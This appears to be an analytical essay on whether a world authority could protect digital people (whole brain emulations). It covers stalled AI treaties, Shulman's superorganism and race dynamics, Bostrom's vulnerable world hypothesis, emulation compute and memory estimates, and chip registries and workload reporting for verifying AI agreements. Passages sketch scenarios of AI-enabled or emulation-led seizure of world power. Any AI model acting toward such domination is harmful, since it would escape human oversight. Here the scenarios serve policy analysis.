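In some ways, atomic weapons would have been easier to control under the Baruch Plan than computers would be under a world authority. Everyone had just seen what the atomic bomb could do, only one country had it, and making more required rare ore and enormous plants. The talks still broke down over who would give up power first. The same problem would arise with digital people. The country leading in emulation would have to open its computers to inspectors before it could be sure its rivals would do the same, and the rivals would have to accept limits while they were behind.

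One failure doesn't prove that every later attempt would fail. Trust was unusually low at the beginning of the Cold War, and historians still argue about whether the United States offered terms that it expected Moscow to accept. Countries later admitted nuclear inspectors with much narrower powers, but the agency that employs them was founded in 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech.

### Agreements on AI in 2026

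As of October 2026, no worldwide agreement gives any international body the power to inspect computers to see which AI systems they run, or to look for digital people. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty on AI and human rights, but it excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue about governing it, but neither can give orders to a country.

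The United States and China, which lead in AI, have so far only agreed to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This is more than the two countries had before, but it falls far short of letting each other's inspectors into data centres.

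Binding rules take years even among countries that already share a parliament and a court. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act covers 27 countries that mostly trust one another, while a world authority would have to include countries that are preparing for war with each other.

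### How AI could change both timetables

The discussion so far has treated the technology and the authority as separate, with uploading arriving in a world governed much like ours. That could happen if neuroscience makes uploading possible without much help from AI. Emulations would then arrive before any AI that could match them, and they might settle the question of world government themselves. A superorganism of loyal, fast-thinking copies could try to take power and set up an authority within months. That authority would arrive in time to stop private abuse, but nobody outside the superorganism would have agreed to it.

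Humans might also become much more intelligent before either technology arrives, for example through embryo selection. More intelligent people might be better at building institutions, but children selected as embryos would take decades to grow up.

AI seems more likely to come first. Karnofsky expects this, and AI researchers have not put much hope in emulation as a way to match human intelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey in which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked what kinds of research would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. None of the respondents from the 100 most-cited authors in AI chose whole brain emulation, although 46% of participants at conferences on general AI did.

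An AI system that could complete the neuroscience needed for uploading could also transform armies and economies. By the time anyone uploads a human, one country or company might have used AI to gain control of the rest of the world, which would create a world authority without any treaty. Or a disaster involving AI might have frightened rival governments into an agreement they would not have signed in 2026. It is therefore a mistake to judge the chances of a world authority only by today's politics.

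Controls on AI chips could also come before uploading. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. If fear of dangerous AI later led governments to agree to track these chips, they would have some of what a monitoring authority needs, including trained inspectors and a list of the largest computers. Giving those inspectors the added duty of protecting digital people would be easier than creating a new authority.

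An authority that began this way might be badly suited to protecting digital people. Its inspectors would probably concentrate on the biggest data centres, but a much smaller computer might be enough to hold one digital person captive. Its purpose would be to protect the public from dangerous programs, and it might well treat a fast-thinking digital person as one of them.

If AI does not speed up neuroscience much, governments probably have several decades before uploading arrives, which is longer than they took to accept nuclear inspectors after the Baruch Plan failed. The danger is that AI could solve the remaining scientific problems within a few years, while the great powers are still arguing about who should go first. In that case, an authority could be ready in time only if governments had already built most of it for some other reason.

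## Why rules in some countries might not be enough

A country could protect digital people with its own laws, but Shulman suggests those laws might not last. They could forbid practices so productive that countries with the laws would fall far behind countries without them.

### Why accepting deletion would pay

People work unevenly because they get tired, bored and distracted, and need sleep. An employer of emulations could save a worker's state at regular intervals, pick the state in which the worker was at their best, and start a fresh copy from it whenever a short job came in. When the copy finished, the employer would delete it and use the hardware for the next one. For a longer job, the employer could let one copy learn the background, save that copy, and start the others from there. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

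Experiments could bring a larger gain than the one-time increase in output from using rested copies, because improvements could build on one another. An employer could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person in different ways, keep the copies who did best and delete the rest. The employer could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive, and the employer would start the next round with those copies.

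Both methods work best with people who do not mind deletion, and Shulman thinks such people exist. Someone who cares more about psychological similarity than about strict identity might see deletion as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening, because a copy saved the night before carries on. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for a country. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. This is only indirect support, because the survey question was about a person with a single successor, not about deleting one copy while others live on. Employers would need only a few volunteers, though, if they could copy them.

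Shared aims would help such a group in other ways. Its members could agree to be deleted after a fixed time, before experience changed their loyalties, so they could trust one another without contracts or courts. They could also avoid selling unlicensed copies of their best-trained worker, which selfish copies might find hard.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hardware for one emulation rents for $1 an hour and a skilled emulation earns $20. Anyone can profit by making another copy. As copies multiply, they compete for jobs and hardware, which pushes wages down and rents up until the two meet at, say, $2. If the members of a superorganism can produce $2.40 worth of work an hour on the same hardware, it can offer $2.20 in rent and still make a profit. That 20% advantage is enough to price out ordinary emulations, who earn $2 and need the hardware to exist. Only those with savings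 or their own hardware could hold out for a while.

### What would happen to a country that refused

Shulman accepts that a government might be able to ban these practices inside its own country, though he suspects that enforcing the ban would take emulated police officers. The difficulty comes from other countries. He cites economic models in which an economy of emulations doubles in size every few weeks or faster, and at that speed a modest difference in growth rates soon produces an enormous difference in size.

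Take two countries that start out equal. The economy without protective rules doubles every four weeks, and the one with them doubles every eight.

| Weeks | Size without the rules | Size with the rules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 52 | 8,192 | 90.5 | 90.5 |

In a year the first economy doubles 13 times and the second 6.5 times, so the first ends up about 90 times as large as the second (2^6.5). At growth rates of 3% and 1.5% a year, the same gap would take about three centuries to open.

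Shulman expects the slower country to either drop its rules or lose its independence. A rival with a large enough lead could disarm everyone else. Even without fighting, it would spread its values as it grew.

A society of superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Each inhabitant therefore faces a 90% chance of death, and if they care about their own survival, the threat of retaliation should keep the peace. For a superorganism, losing 90% of its members is no worse than the deletions it carries out every day, provided it can replace them on new hardware. If its economy doubled every four weeks, it could recover from a tenfold loss in a little over thirteen weeks. Real retaliation would presumably hit factories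 and power stations too, which would slow the recovery, but deterrence would still be weaker than between countries whose people want to live.

This is why Shulman looks to a singleton to control the competition. He adds that superorganisms could make one easier to build, for example by supplying joint inspection teams that rival countries could trust.

### What the growth gap depends on

The ninetyfold gap appears only if protective rules lower the rate of growth. Suppose instead that both economies double every four weeks, but the country with the rules cannot use rested copies and so produces a third as much from the same hardware. It then stays at a third of its rival's size, about six weeks behind. It would probably fall somewhat further behind, because it would have less to invest. That would be frightening with an aggressive neighbour, but a few law-abiding countries could make up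 the difference by forming an alliance.

Whether the rules would slow growth depends on what they forbid. Banning the torture of digital people for amusement would have almost no effect on growth, but banning experiments on their minds could slow it a great deal, because in Shulman's account gains accumulate through those experiments. The experiments also seem most likely to cause severe suffering, since most of the altered copies would end up impaired or ill. Banning only the worst treatment might still slow growth, because some of that treatment might also be the most profitable.

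Growth this fast is a large assumption. An economy that grew 8,192-fold in a year would need a similar increase in chips and electricity, or would have to use them far more efficiently. Emulated engineers might design a chip factory in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build it. If construction were the bottleneck, a country that treated its engineers ruthlessly might grow hardly any faster than one that treated them well.

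The pressure to mistreat digital people also depends on emulations doing most of the work. If powerful AI comes before uploading, as Karnofsky expects, AI systems may already be doing that work when the first emulations arrive. A country could then give digital people generous rights without slowing its growth much. Countries would still compete over how they used their AI systems, but mistreating digital people would give them little advantage.

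Shulman's conclusion is therefore most convincing if emulations arrive before comparable AI, hardware is quick to build, and experiments on minds keep producing useful results. Nobody knows how likely that combination is, and Shulman presents the paper as a brief sketch.

### Hanson's reply

Shulman takes much of his economics from Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations. Hanson told the podcast *The Jim Rutt Show* that emulations would disrupt society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But in *Shulman On Superorgs* he argues that huge groups with a single set of values would probably not win.

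Hanson first argues from history. Cells in one body, or workers in one firm, often serve a common purpose, but species and nations are much less unified. If sharing values were easy and brought large advantages, evolution and competition should already have produced more of it at large scales. Values may be intertwined with everything else a mind has learned, which could make it hard to find and correct every difference. Hanson suspects that Shulman instead thinks of a mind's values as a small file that one could install in every member of a group. Shared values also don't guarantee coordination, since people who want the same thing can still get in one another's way.

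Copying everyone from one template would also hold back innovation. Suppose one copy becomes an excellent surgeon and another an excellent engineer. There may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind, so a superorganism that keeps returning to a single template has to settle for someone fairly good at both. Rivals who let their copies specialise would do better at each job. Shulman's proposal could avoid some of this by keeping a separate template for each profession, but the templates' values might then diverge too.

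Hanson mainly argues that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains without any special loyalty. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Society would need property law anyway to stop strangers from stealing or enslaving copies, and extending that law to dealings within a group of copies would take little extra effort. Hanson allows that workers in one trade might all be copies of the same highly trained person and might cooperate a little better as a result, but he sees no reason for this to grow into a worldwide group.

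This is a good reply to the claim that superorganisms would take over. If Hanson is right, the war example also becomes less worrying, because few countries would be made up of people who didn't mind losing 90% of their population. But the reply does much less to show that national rules would be enough. Emulations would still compete until wages fell to the cost of hardware, and lives would still end when the money ran out, though by contract rather than out of loyalty. A country that refused to enforce those contracts could still lose business to one that did.

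### Whether the competitive outcome would be bad

This pressure on countries matters less if the world it leads to is tolerable. *Superintelligence 18*, a later session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, includes a defence of such a world. One participant, apparently Hanson, argues that low wages are very different from slavery, since most people in history were poor but did not live as slaves do. Poor emulations would work long hours, but they need never be hungry, cold, ill or in pain, and their virtual homes could look luxurious by present standards.

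Others in the discussion replied that emulations who cared about nice surroundings would lose out to those who cared only about work. The defender answered that a luxurious room need not be distracting. Competition also gives employers some reason to keep workers comfortable. If employers run copies saved at peak performance, workers will be rested and alert for most of their working hours.

In a longer passage reproduced there, Hanson compares people who reject this future with parents who disown their children. Foragers criticised the way farmers lived, and farmers criticised industrial life. He asks readers to look closely at what emulations would enjoy and take pride in before condemning that world, but he accepts that some may still reject it.

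This advice is sensible, but workers' satisfaction is weaker evidence when employers have chosen them for being satisfied. Bostrom's chapter, as the session summarises it, raises the possibility that minds in such an economy would resemble slaves selected to like their position. He leaves open whether emulations would be happy working all the time. Hanson's defence also doesn't address the impaired copies that failed experiments would leave behind. But if most workers were content, many people would not consider their short lives a strong enough reason to create a world authority.

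The same discussion shows how hard it would be to keep everyone well off while letting people copy themselves freely. One participant suggested treating all the copies of a person as a single family with a fixed number of votes and a basic income, so that a family that copied too much would impoverish only itself. Critics replied that families that spent everything on competition would threaten those that did not, so somebody would have to restrain the competitive ones. The proposer assumed a body strong enough to enforce the law on every family, which would be a singleton if the families were spread across different countries.

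### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes a broader argument for global control that does not depend on emulations. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, and none has destroyed the civilisation that invented it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The secret would eventually have spread, and some of the world's billions of people would have used it.

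The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

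- Countries cannot police people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens.
- The world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom does not expect changing people's motives to help much. He guesses that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because one person with a sufficiently powerful weapon is enough to cause a catastrophe. He therefore concentrates on policing and global governance. Some dangers would require both, since governments might have to watch individuals closely, and global governance would have to ensure that every government did so.

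To show what extreme policing might involve, Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output. The $140 is the price at which the scheme would become affordable, and he gives no breakdown of what it would cost to build. For about 7.7 billion people in 2019, the bill would have been nearly $1.1 trillion, which is under 1% of world output only after adjusting for price differences between countries. The device would record an owner typing a command to start a program, but finding out what the program was doing to a digital person inside it would be a separate expense.

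Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true. He says that surveillance and global governance could have very bad consequences, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

Hanson questions both the danger and the remedy in his 2018 post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper. He says he has never seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he quotes Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend of this kind and not found one. Past data cannot rule out the sudden change Bostrom fears, but they count against claims that it is already under way. Hanson also warns against designing institutions around extreme and unlikely cases. He argues that anyone who looks for new dangers that more government could prevent should look as hard for new ones it could cause.

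The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. Oppression may turn some of its victims against humanity, and watching everyone more closely in response would produce more such people. His main example is a character in a novel, so this is a possibility worth studying rather than an established effect. He proposes mapping which technologies are likely to be dangerous before anyone develops them. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a more powerful global government would probably increase the risk of catastrophe overall. One contributor to the discussion of that essay adds that narrower defences, such as very good vaccines, could deal with an engineered disease without mass surveillance.

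### Whether the argument covers harm inside a computer

Bostrom's argument is persuasive largely because the disaster would be so large. People who hate surveillance might accept it to save their own cities, and even a small chance of failure would be intolerable. But the secret abuse of digital people would not destroy any cities, and everyone outside the computer could carry on as before.

Killing 15% of eight billion people, Bostrom's threshold, would take away about 48 billion years of life if each victim lost forty years. The owner with ten fast copies would cause 10,000 years of suffering a year, so it would take 4.8 million such owners to match that loss in a single year, or 48,000 over a century. This comparison is rough, because a year of torture is not equivalent to a lost year of life, and many people would think it worse. Even so, a handful of private sadists would fall far short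 of the threshold, though an economy built on abuse could pass it.

Partial success helps more against the abuse of digital people than against weapons that can kill billions. If one person with a homemade bomb or virus could kill that many, stopping 99 out of 100 attackers would still leave a catastrophe. But a policy that prevented 90% of abuse would spare 90% of the victims. A group of countries that protected digital people well would therefore do a great deal of good even if others refused to join, provided the abusers and their stolen files did not move to countries outside the group.

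Political support would also be harder to find. Bostrom expects that governments would build his surveillance system quickly after losing a few cities, but might never act on a danger that came without such obvious warnings. Abuse of digital people on a private computer might produce no warning at all. Voters would have to give up privacy to protect strangers whose suffering they could not see.

Bostrom's argument applies better to competition between countries. He describes some dangers that arise because powerful governments gain from doing something destructive, and others because many people each do a little harm for profit. The race Shulman describes has features of both. If it led to a devastating war, or to a future without conscious experience, it would meet Bostrom's standard by any measure.

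### Havens and rivals

There are two reasons why protection might have to reach every country, and they call for different remedies.

Abusers could evade a national ban by going abroad. If one country bans the mistreatment of digital people, a citizen could rent a server in a country that does not. Bostrom describes a similar problem with dangerous biological research, which people can do wherever the rules are weakest. He also compares a country that refuses to watch for weapons from such research to a failed state that shelters pirates. Moving abuse abroad is especially easy with digital people because they can be sent as files.

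A haven harms the people held there, but it does not make good laws too expensive for other countries, which can go on protecting everyone on their own computers. To close the haven, investigators need to reach particular machines abroad and the people who pay for them. The rule they enforce can be narrow, such as a ban on torture, and most governments would give up little by accepting it. A small country that earned fees from abusers might give in to modest pressure from its trading partners. But even one remaining haven could hold the stolen files if it had enough computers.

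Competitive pressure is a separate problem because a country that grows faster by experimenting on its digital workers may do so openly, and discovering the practice would not stop it. Other countries would have to persuade or force it to stop, or find a way to keep up without copying it. This pressure would come from great powers, since a small country with few computers could never outgrow the others. An agreement between the two or three largest economies might therefore be enough if no other country could catch up.

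That agreement would have to limit profitable practices that every member would be tempted to adopt, such as altering minds and copying the most compliant workers. It would also have to work quickly, because in the example of the two economies, a country that broke the rules would be twice the size of its rival after eight weeks. Stopping the race requires fewer countries than chasing abusers into havens, which takes wide reach but only limited power over governments. But somebody has to be able to restrain the strongest of the countries in the race.

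## Which computers could run a digital person

Whoever protects digital people, whether a world authority or an alliance, has to know which computers to watch. Inspectors would have a few thousand buildings to visit if only the largest data centres could run a digital person, but they would have to look inside people's homes if a gaming computer could. That depends mainly on how much computing power an emulation needs, and reasonable estimates differ by a factor of ten million or more.

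These estimates are usually in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does each second. The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022, is a convenient yardstick. At its peak it does about 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second.

### How much detail the model needs

The best-known estimates come from a 2007 Oxford workshop of neuroscientists and computing experts. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computing power needed to copy a brain at each level of detail. The estimates multiply the number of parts in the model by the operations needed to update each part and the number of updates per second. For example, to track the voltage inside each neuron, a programmer divides the neuron into about 10,000 short compartments, which makes 10^15 compartments for 10^11 neurons. If each compartment takes 1,000 operations to update and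 needs 10,000 updates a second, the total is 10^22 FLOP/s.

The table gives four of their levels. The last two columns show their figures divided by the H100's peak speed and by its 80 gigabytes of memory.

| What the model follows | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | H100s for speed | H100s for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 1 | 625 |
| Firing of each neuron, state of each connection | 10^18 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
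| Voltages and ion channels inside each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 10 million | 125,000 |
| Chemical concentrations inside each neuron as well | 10^25 | 1 million | 10 billion | 12.5 million |

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop expected an emulation to need one of the last three levels. Two hoped a coarser level would be enough. Two others thought the first emulations might have to track the states or positions of protein complexes, which would take 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP/s, far more than any foreseeable computer could provide.

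Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures debatable, and the inputs they list for the second row multiply to 10^19, ten times the total they give. Their forecasts of when a million dollars would buy 10^18 FLOP/s also varied widely, from 2019 on the faster of two trends they considered to 2042 on the slower. The 2019 forecast was too early. The supercomputer El Capitan reached 10^18 FLOP/s in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a supercomputer at $600 million. The 2042 forecast could still prove right.

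Carlsmith (2020) gives a much lower figure in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith considers estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The *Digital People FAQ* relies on this work for its guess that today's hardware could run a digital person.

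But Carlsmith estimated how much computing it would take to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. A program could meet that standard without being an emulation of anyone. The estimate also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough. So 10^15 may be a good estimate for an artificial worker but much too low for a particular person with all their memories.

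Zanichelli and colleagues offer newer figures for two simplified models. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and includes the brief changes in a connection's strength that follow repeated firing. It needs about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, nearly all to update the connections between neurons. It leaves out several things that may matter, including the chemicals that adjust activity across whole brain regions, and it can't form lasting memories. The researchers warn that a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments, and that the requirement will stay "radically uncertain" until neuroscientists know which details an emulation can omit.

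### What real chips can do

Dividing the computing speed a brain simulation needs by a chip's peak speed underestimates the number of chips required. An H100 reaches 10^15 FLOP/s only on circuits built to multiply large grids of numbers, which suits AI models. Simulating a brain requires a huge number of small, irregular updates. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online essay from 2026, argues that such a simulation could not use those circuits and would get about 67 trillion operations a second from each chip, a fifteenth of the peak. At that speed, a simulation that needs 10^15, 10^18 or 10^22 FLOP/s would take about 15, 15,000 or 150 million chips.

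The essay cites a forecast that all the world's AI chips would together equal about 18 million H100s at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. If an emulation needs 10^22 FLOP/s, all those chips together could not run one person at normal speed. If it needs 10^18, they could run thousands, given enough memory. The author used an AI model for many of the calculations and calls them rough, so they are useful for comparing possibilities but not for setting a legal limit.

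### Memory and moving data

A computer also has to hold the whole person in memory while it runs them. The brain has about 170 trillion connections, and the computer has to store where each one leads and what state it is in. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that this would take about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes, for a person who can learn. That would fill the memory of about 44,000 H100s, or about 12,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which came out in 2025 and have 288 gigabytes each.

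The chips must also move this data quickly enough. In the simplest kind of simulation, the computer updates every connection 10,000 times a second, whether or not anything has happened there. At 16 bytes per connection, it would have to read 27 million terabytes a second. An H100 can read about three terabytes a second from its own memory, so this would take nine million H100s.

Programmers can avoid most of that work. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second, so nearly all the updates would be unnecessary. An event-driven simulation updates a connection only when a signal arrives. According to the essay, this would cut data movement so much that memory size would become the main limit. Its central estimate is about 20,000 H100s per person, with a best case of about 10,000 and a worst case of about 40,000. The central and best cases assume that programmers could delete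 many of the weakest connections without harming the person, which nobody has tested.

Memory has improved much more slowly than processing. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, had 41 trillion FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. Zanichelli and colleagues compare it with El Capitan, which is about 42,000 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory. A law based only on FLOP/s could therefore cover many fast computers without enough memory to hold a digital person, and miss slower ones with enough.

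The need for memory also makes private abuse harder. At about $2 an hour each, 20,000 H100s would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. Inflicting 10,000 years of experience in one calendar year would cost around $3.5 trillion. Stealing a person would also be slow, because the file would be too large for a memory stick and sending 3.5 petabytes over a fast home internet connection of one gigabit a second would take almost eleven months. A thief could, however, compress the file or carry it away on larger drives.

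Running a digital person much faster than normal may be harder still. The chips simulating one brain have to stay synchronized, and at normal speed each step of the simulation lasts a tenth of a millisecond. The essay estimates that its 20,000 chips could run a person at about five times normal speed. At 100 times normal speed, a step would last one microsecond, roughly the time a message takes to cross the network and back. Running someone at 1,000 times normal speed would therefore require hardware of a different design. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss chips built specially to imitate neurons, which might help. But an owner who could not run anyone that fast could still run more copies.

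### Why a speed limit would not keep people off small computers

Suppose an emulation needs 10^18 FLOP/s to run at normal speed, and the law requires inspection of every computer at least that fast. A computer a tenth as fast would be exempt, but it could still run a digital person if it had enough memory. The person would experience 2.4 hours for each day that passed outside. On a computer a hundredth as fast, they would experience about 3.7 days each year. They would not notice the slowdown if the owner slowed their virtual environment by the same amount.

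So the law would limit how much a digital person could experience on an uninspected computer, but it would not stop anyone from keeping a person there. The limit would still help by reducing the suffering possible on each computer. But a million uninspected computers, each with enough memory for a digital person and a tenth of the speed needed to run one in real time, could together run 100,000 years of experience every year.

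In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections on 27 processors, taking 50 days to simulate one second of brain activity. The computers didn't have enough memory to store the connections, so the program generated them again whenever it needed them. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this method would not work for an emulation. A program can regenerate random connections from a formula, but a person's connections come from their genes and experiences, so the computer has to store them.

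An owner who could not afford enough fast memory might keep the person on ordinary drives and load the data a little at a time. In an event-driven simulation, each second of experience would require reading and writing at least 10 petabytes. A fast drive that moves 10 gigabytes a second would need about twelve days to do this. In 80 years of continuous running, the person would experience about 40 minutes. A limit on fast memory would therefore be harder to get around than a limit on speed, at least until programmers found a way to store the person in much less data.

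People could also get around either limit by linking small computers together. If computers in different homes had to wait for one another at every step, and a message took 20 milliseconds to travel over the internet and back, the person would run about 200 times slower than normal. Programmers might reduce this slowdown, because signals between distant parts of a real brain also take several milliseconds. Inspectors would have to find these networks even though no single computer in them would look unusual.

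### How quickly a limit would go out of date

Better software would let smaller computers do the same work. Suppose each year's improvements cut the computing an emulation needs to a third of what it was the year before. This is an assumption, chosen to resemble the fast progress of AI software. After t years, a need of 10^18 FLOP/s would have fallen to 10^18 ÷ 3^t. It would reach 10^15 when 3^t = 1,000, which takes

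t = log 1,000 ÷ log 3 ≈ 6.3 years.

An emulation that once needed the peak speed of a thousand H100s would then need only one. Starting from 10^22 FLOP/s, getting down to one H100 would take 14.7 years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak chip speeds have also grown, by about threefold every two years. If that continued alongside the software gains, a single new chip could replace the original thousand after about 4.2 years. If software efficiency grew by only 50% a year and chips stayed the same, replacing the thousand with one would take 17 years.

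Memory could delay this for much longer. Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008 that the amount of memory a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 4.8 years. Even if that rate continued, the price of memory for a 3.5-petabyte person would take about 22 years to fall to today's price for the memory on one H100. If the person could survive it, deleting nine-tenths of the connections would shorten the wait by almost five years.

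There are good reasons to expect emulation software to improve more slowly than AI software. AI developers can replace any part of a system as long as the new version does the job, but emulation developers have to preserve the same person, including memories that may not come up for years. A shortcut might pass every one-minute test and still change how someone forms habits or recovers from grief, which could take months of running to discover. Some of the largest savings may also be available only once, such as switching to event-driven simulation, which might cut the whole program's computation by a factor of 10 to 50.

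Still, nobody has tried very hard to make these programs efficient. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers who model brains have only recently begun to use AI chips on a large scale. In one comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, a simplified neuron model needed 13 operations to simulate a millisecond of activity, while a standard detailed model needed 1,200. The simplified model could reproduce at least as many kinds of firing. If it is good enough, simulating neurons would take about one-ninetieth as much computation.

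Developers might also use distillation, which means training a much smaller AI system to imitate an emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that this could work for a few seconds of behaviour but probably would not capture how someone changes over years. Collecting the training data might also require running the original emulation for years. It is unclear whether the smaller system would be conscious, so it might not need protecting.

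The need for accuracy is less reassuring when the owner is cruel, because a torturer might not care whether a copy could form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation whose connections never changed would be severely confused and unable to remember anything new. That person could presumably still be in pain, and would need less memory and computing than a healthy one. Inspectors should therefore base their limit on the least powerful computer that could run an emulation capable of suffering, which may be much less powerful than the computer needed to run one that could hold a job.

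### A few thousand sites or every home

If one digital person needs 20,000 H100s, the forecast for the end of 2026 implies that at most 2,000 clusters in the world could run one at normal speed, even if every AI chip belonged to a cluster of exactly the right size. The real number would be lower, because some clusters are much larger and many chips sit in smaller groups. xAI's Colossus cluster, built with 100,000 H100s, could run about five people. The chips for one person would use up to 14 megawatts of electricity, so the building housing them would be hard to hide. Inspectors would deal mostly with governments and large companies and could leave ordinary people's computers alone.

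If a digital person needed only 10^15 FLOP/s and very little memory, however, consumer hardware could run one. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card from 2025, does about 10^14 operations a second, so ten of them could run the person at normal speed, and one could do it at a tenth of that speed. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, though most are slower than this one and it is unclear how many of the fastest are in private homes. To be sure that nobody was holding a digital person captive, the authority would have to monitor what ordinary people ran on their own devices.

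That second world is still some way off because of memory. Even the coarsest model in the table needs 50 terabytes, which would take more than 1,500 RTX 5090 cards with 32 gigabytes each. There could also be a long period in between, when running a digital person takes about a thousand chips. The stock of chips forecast for 2026 would be enough for 40,000 such clusters, and their owners could include universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies.

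The first emulations will probably run at large sites, so an authority could begin with inspections that most people would never notice. As emulations became cheaper, it would have to inspect smaller and smaller computers to protect the same people. Eventually it would have to choose between inspecting private homes and accepting that some digital people would live, and perhaps suffer, on uninspected computers.

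## How an authority could inspect what computers are running

An authority with a list of the computers that could run a digital person would know where to look, but not what those computers were running. The most detailed plans for finding out come from researchers who want rival countries to be able to check one another's AI projects. Some of their methods, designed for AI, could harm a digital person running on an inspected computer.

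*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, divides inspection into four checks. If a company says that its data centre forecasts the weather, inspectors have to confirm that it runs the forecasts, that the forecasts break no rules, that the chips do nothing else, and that the company has no other data centre. Inspectors have to do all four checks well, because a company that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest one.

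Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, but that most other verification tools need years of research. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 such tools by how close they are to working. The table shows one chip's path through a monitoring system, with Ansari's ratings in the last column.

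| Step | What the authority learns | What people must trust it with | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the chip | How many chips exist and who bought them | A list of owners | Needs engineering |
| Track its location | Roughly where the chip is | A map of data centres, including military ones | Needs engineering |
| Report its workload | Which program it ran, on what data | Trade secrets and private lives | Needs research |
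| Visit the site | Whether the hardware matches the records | Entry to the building | Ready |
| Disable the chip | Nothing new | The power to stop a country's computers | Needs research |

### Registering and tracking the chip

The maker of each chip would give it a unique number at the factory and enter it in a registry. Each later owner would add an entry until somebody destroyed the chip. A registry is easier to run while few factories can make advanced chips, and according to Ansari, fewer than two dozen could in 2023.

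A hardware registry meant to protect digital people would have to cover more than AI chips. Scher and Thiergart expect an AI agreement to cover only the chips it names as AI chips, but a brain simulation could also run on ordinary processors. Since a digital person may need memory more than speed, the registry should also list large stores of fast memory. It would then include many owners who have nothing to do with AI.

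Inspectors could check where the chips are by counting them, installing cameras and returning to examine a random sample. Chips could also help prove their own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the question was sent puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

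Checking a chip's location this way works only if the secret key that identifies the chip stays inside it. The check gives only an approximate location, which many owners would welcome, because the authority could learn which country a chip was in without learning which building. Countries may be willing to reveal more than that. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

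### Finding out what the chip is doing

The most direct source of information is the chip. A chip with a feature called secure boot starts only with system software that an approved party has signed. That software could record which program the chip ran and on what data, then sign the record with the chip's key. The authority would receive the signed record and could check it without taking a copy of the program.

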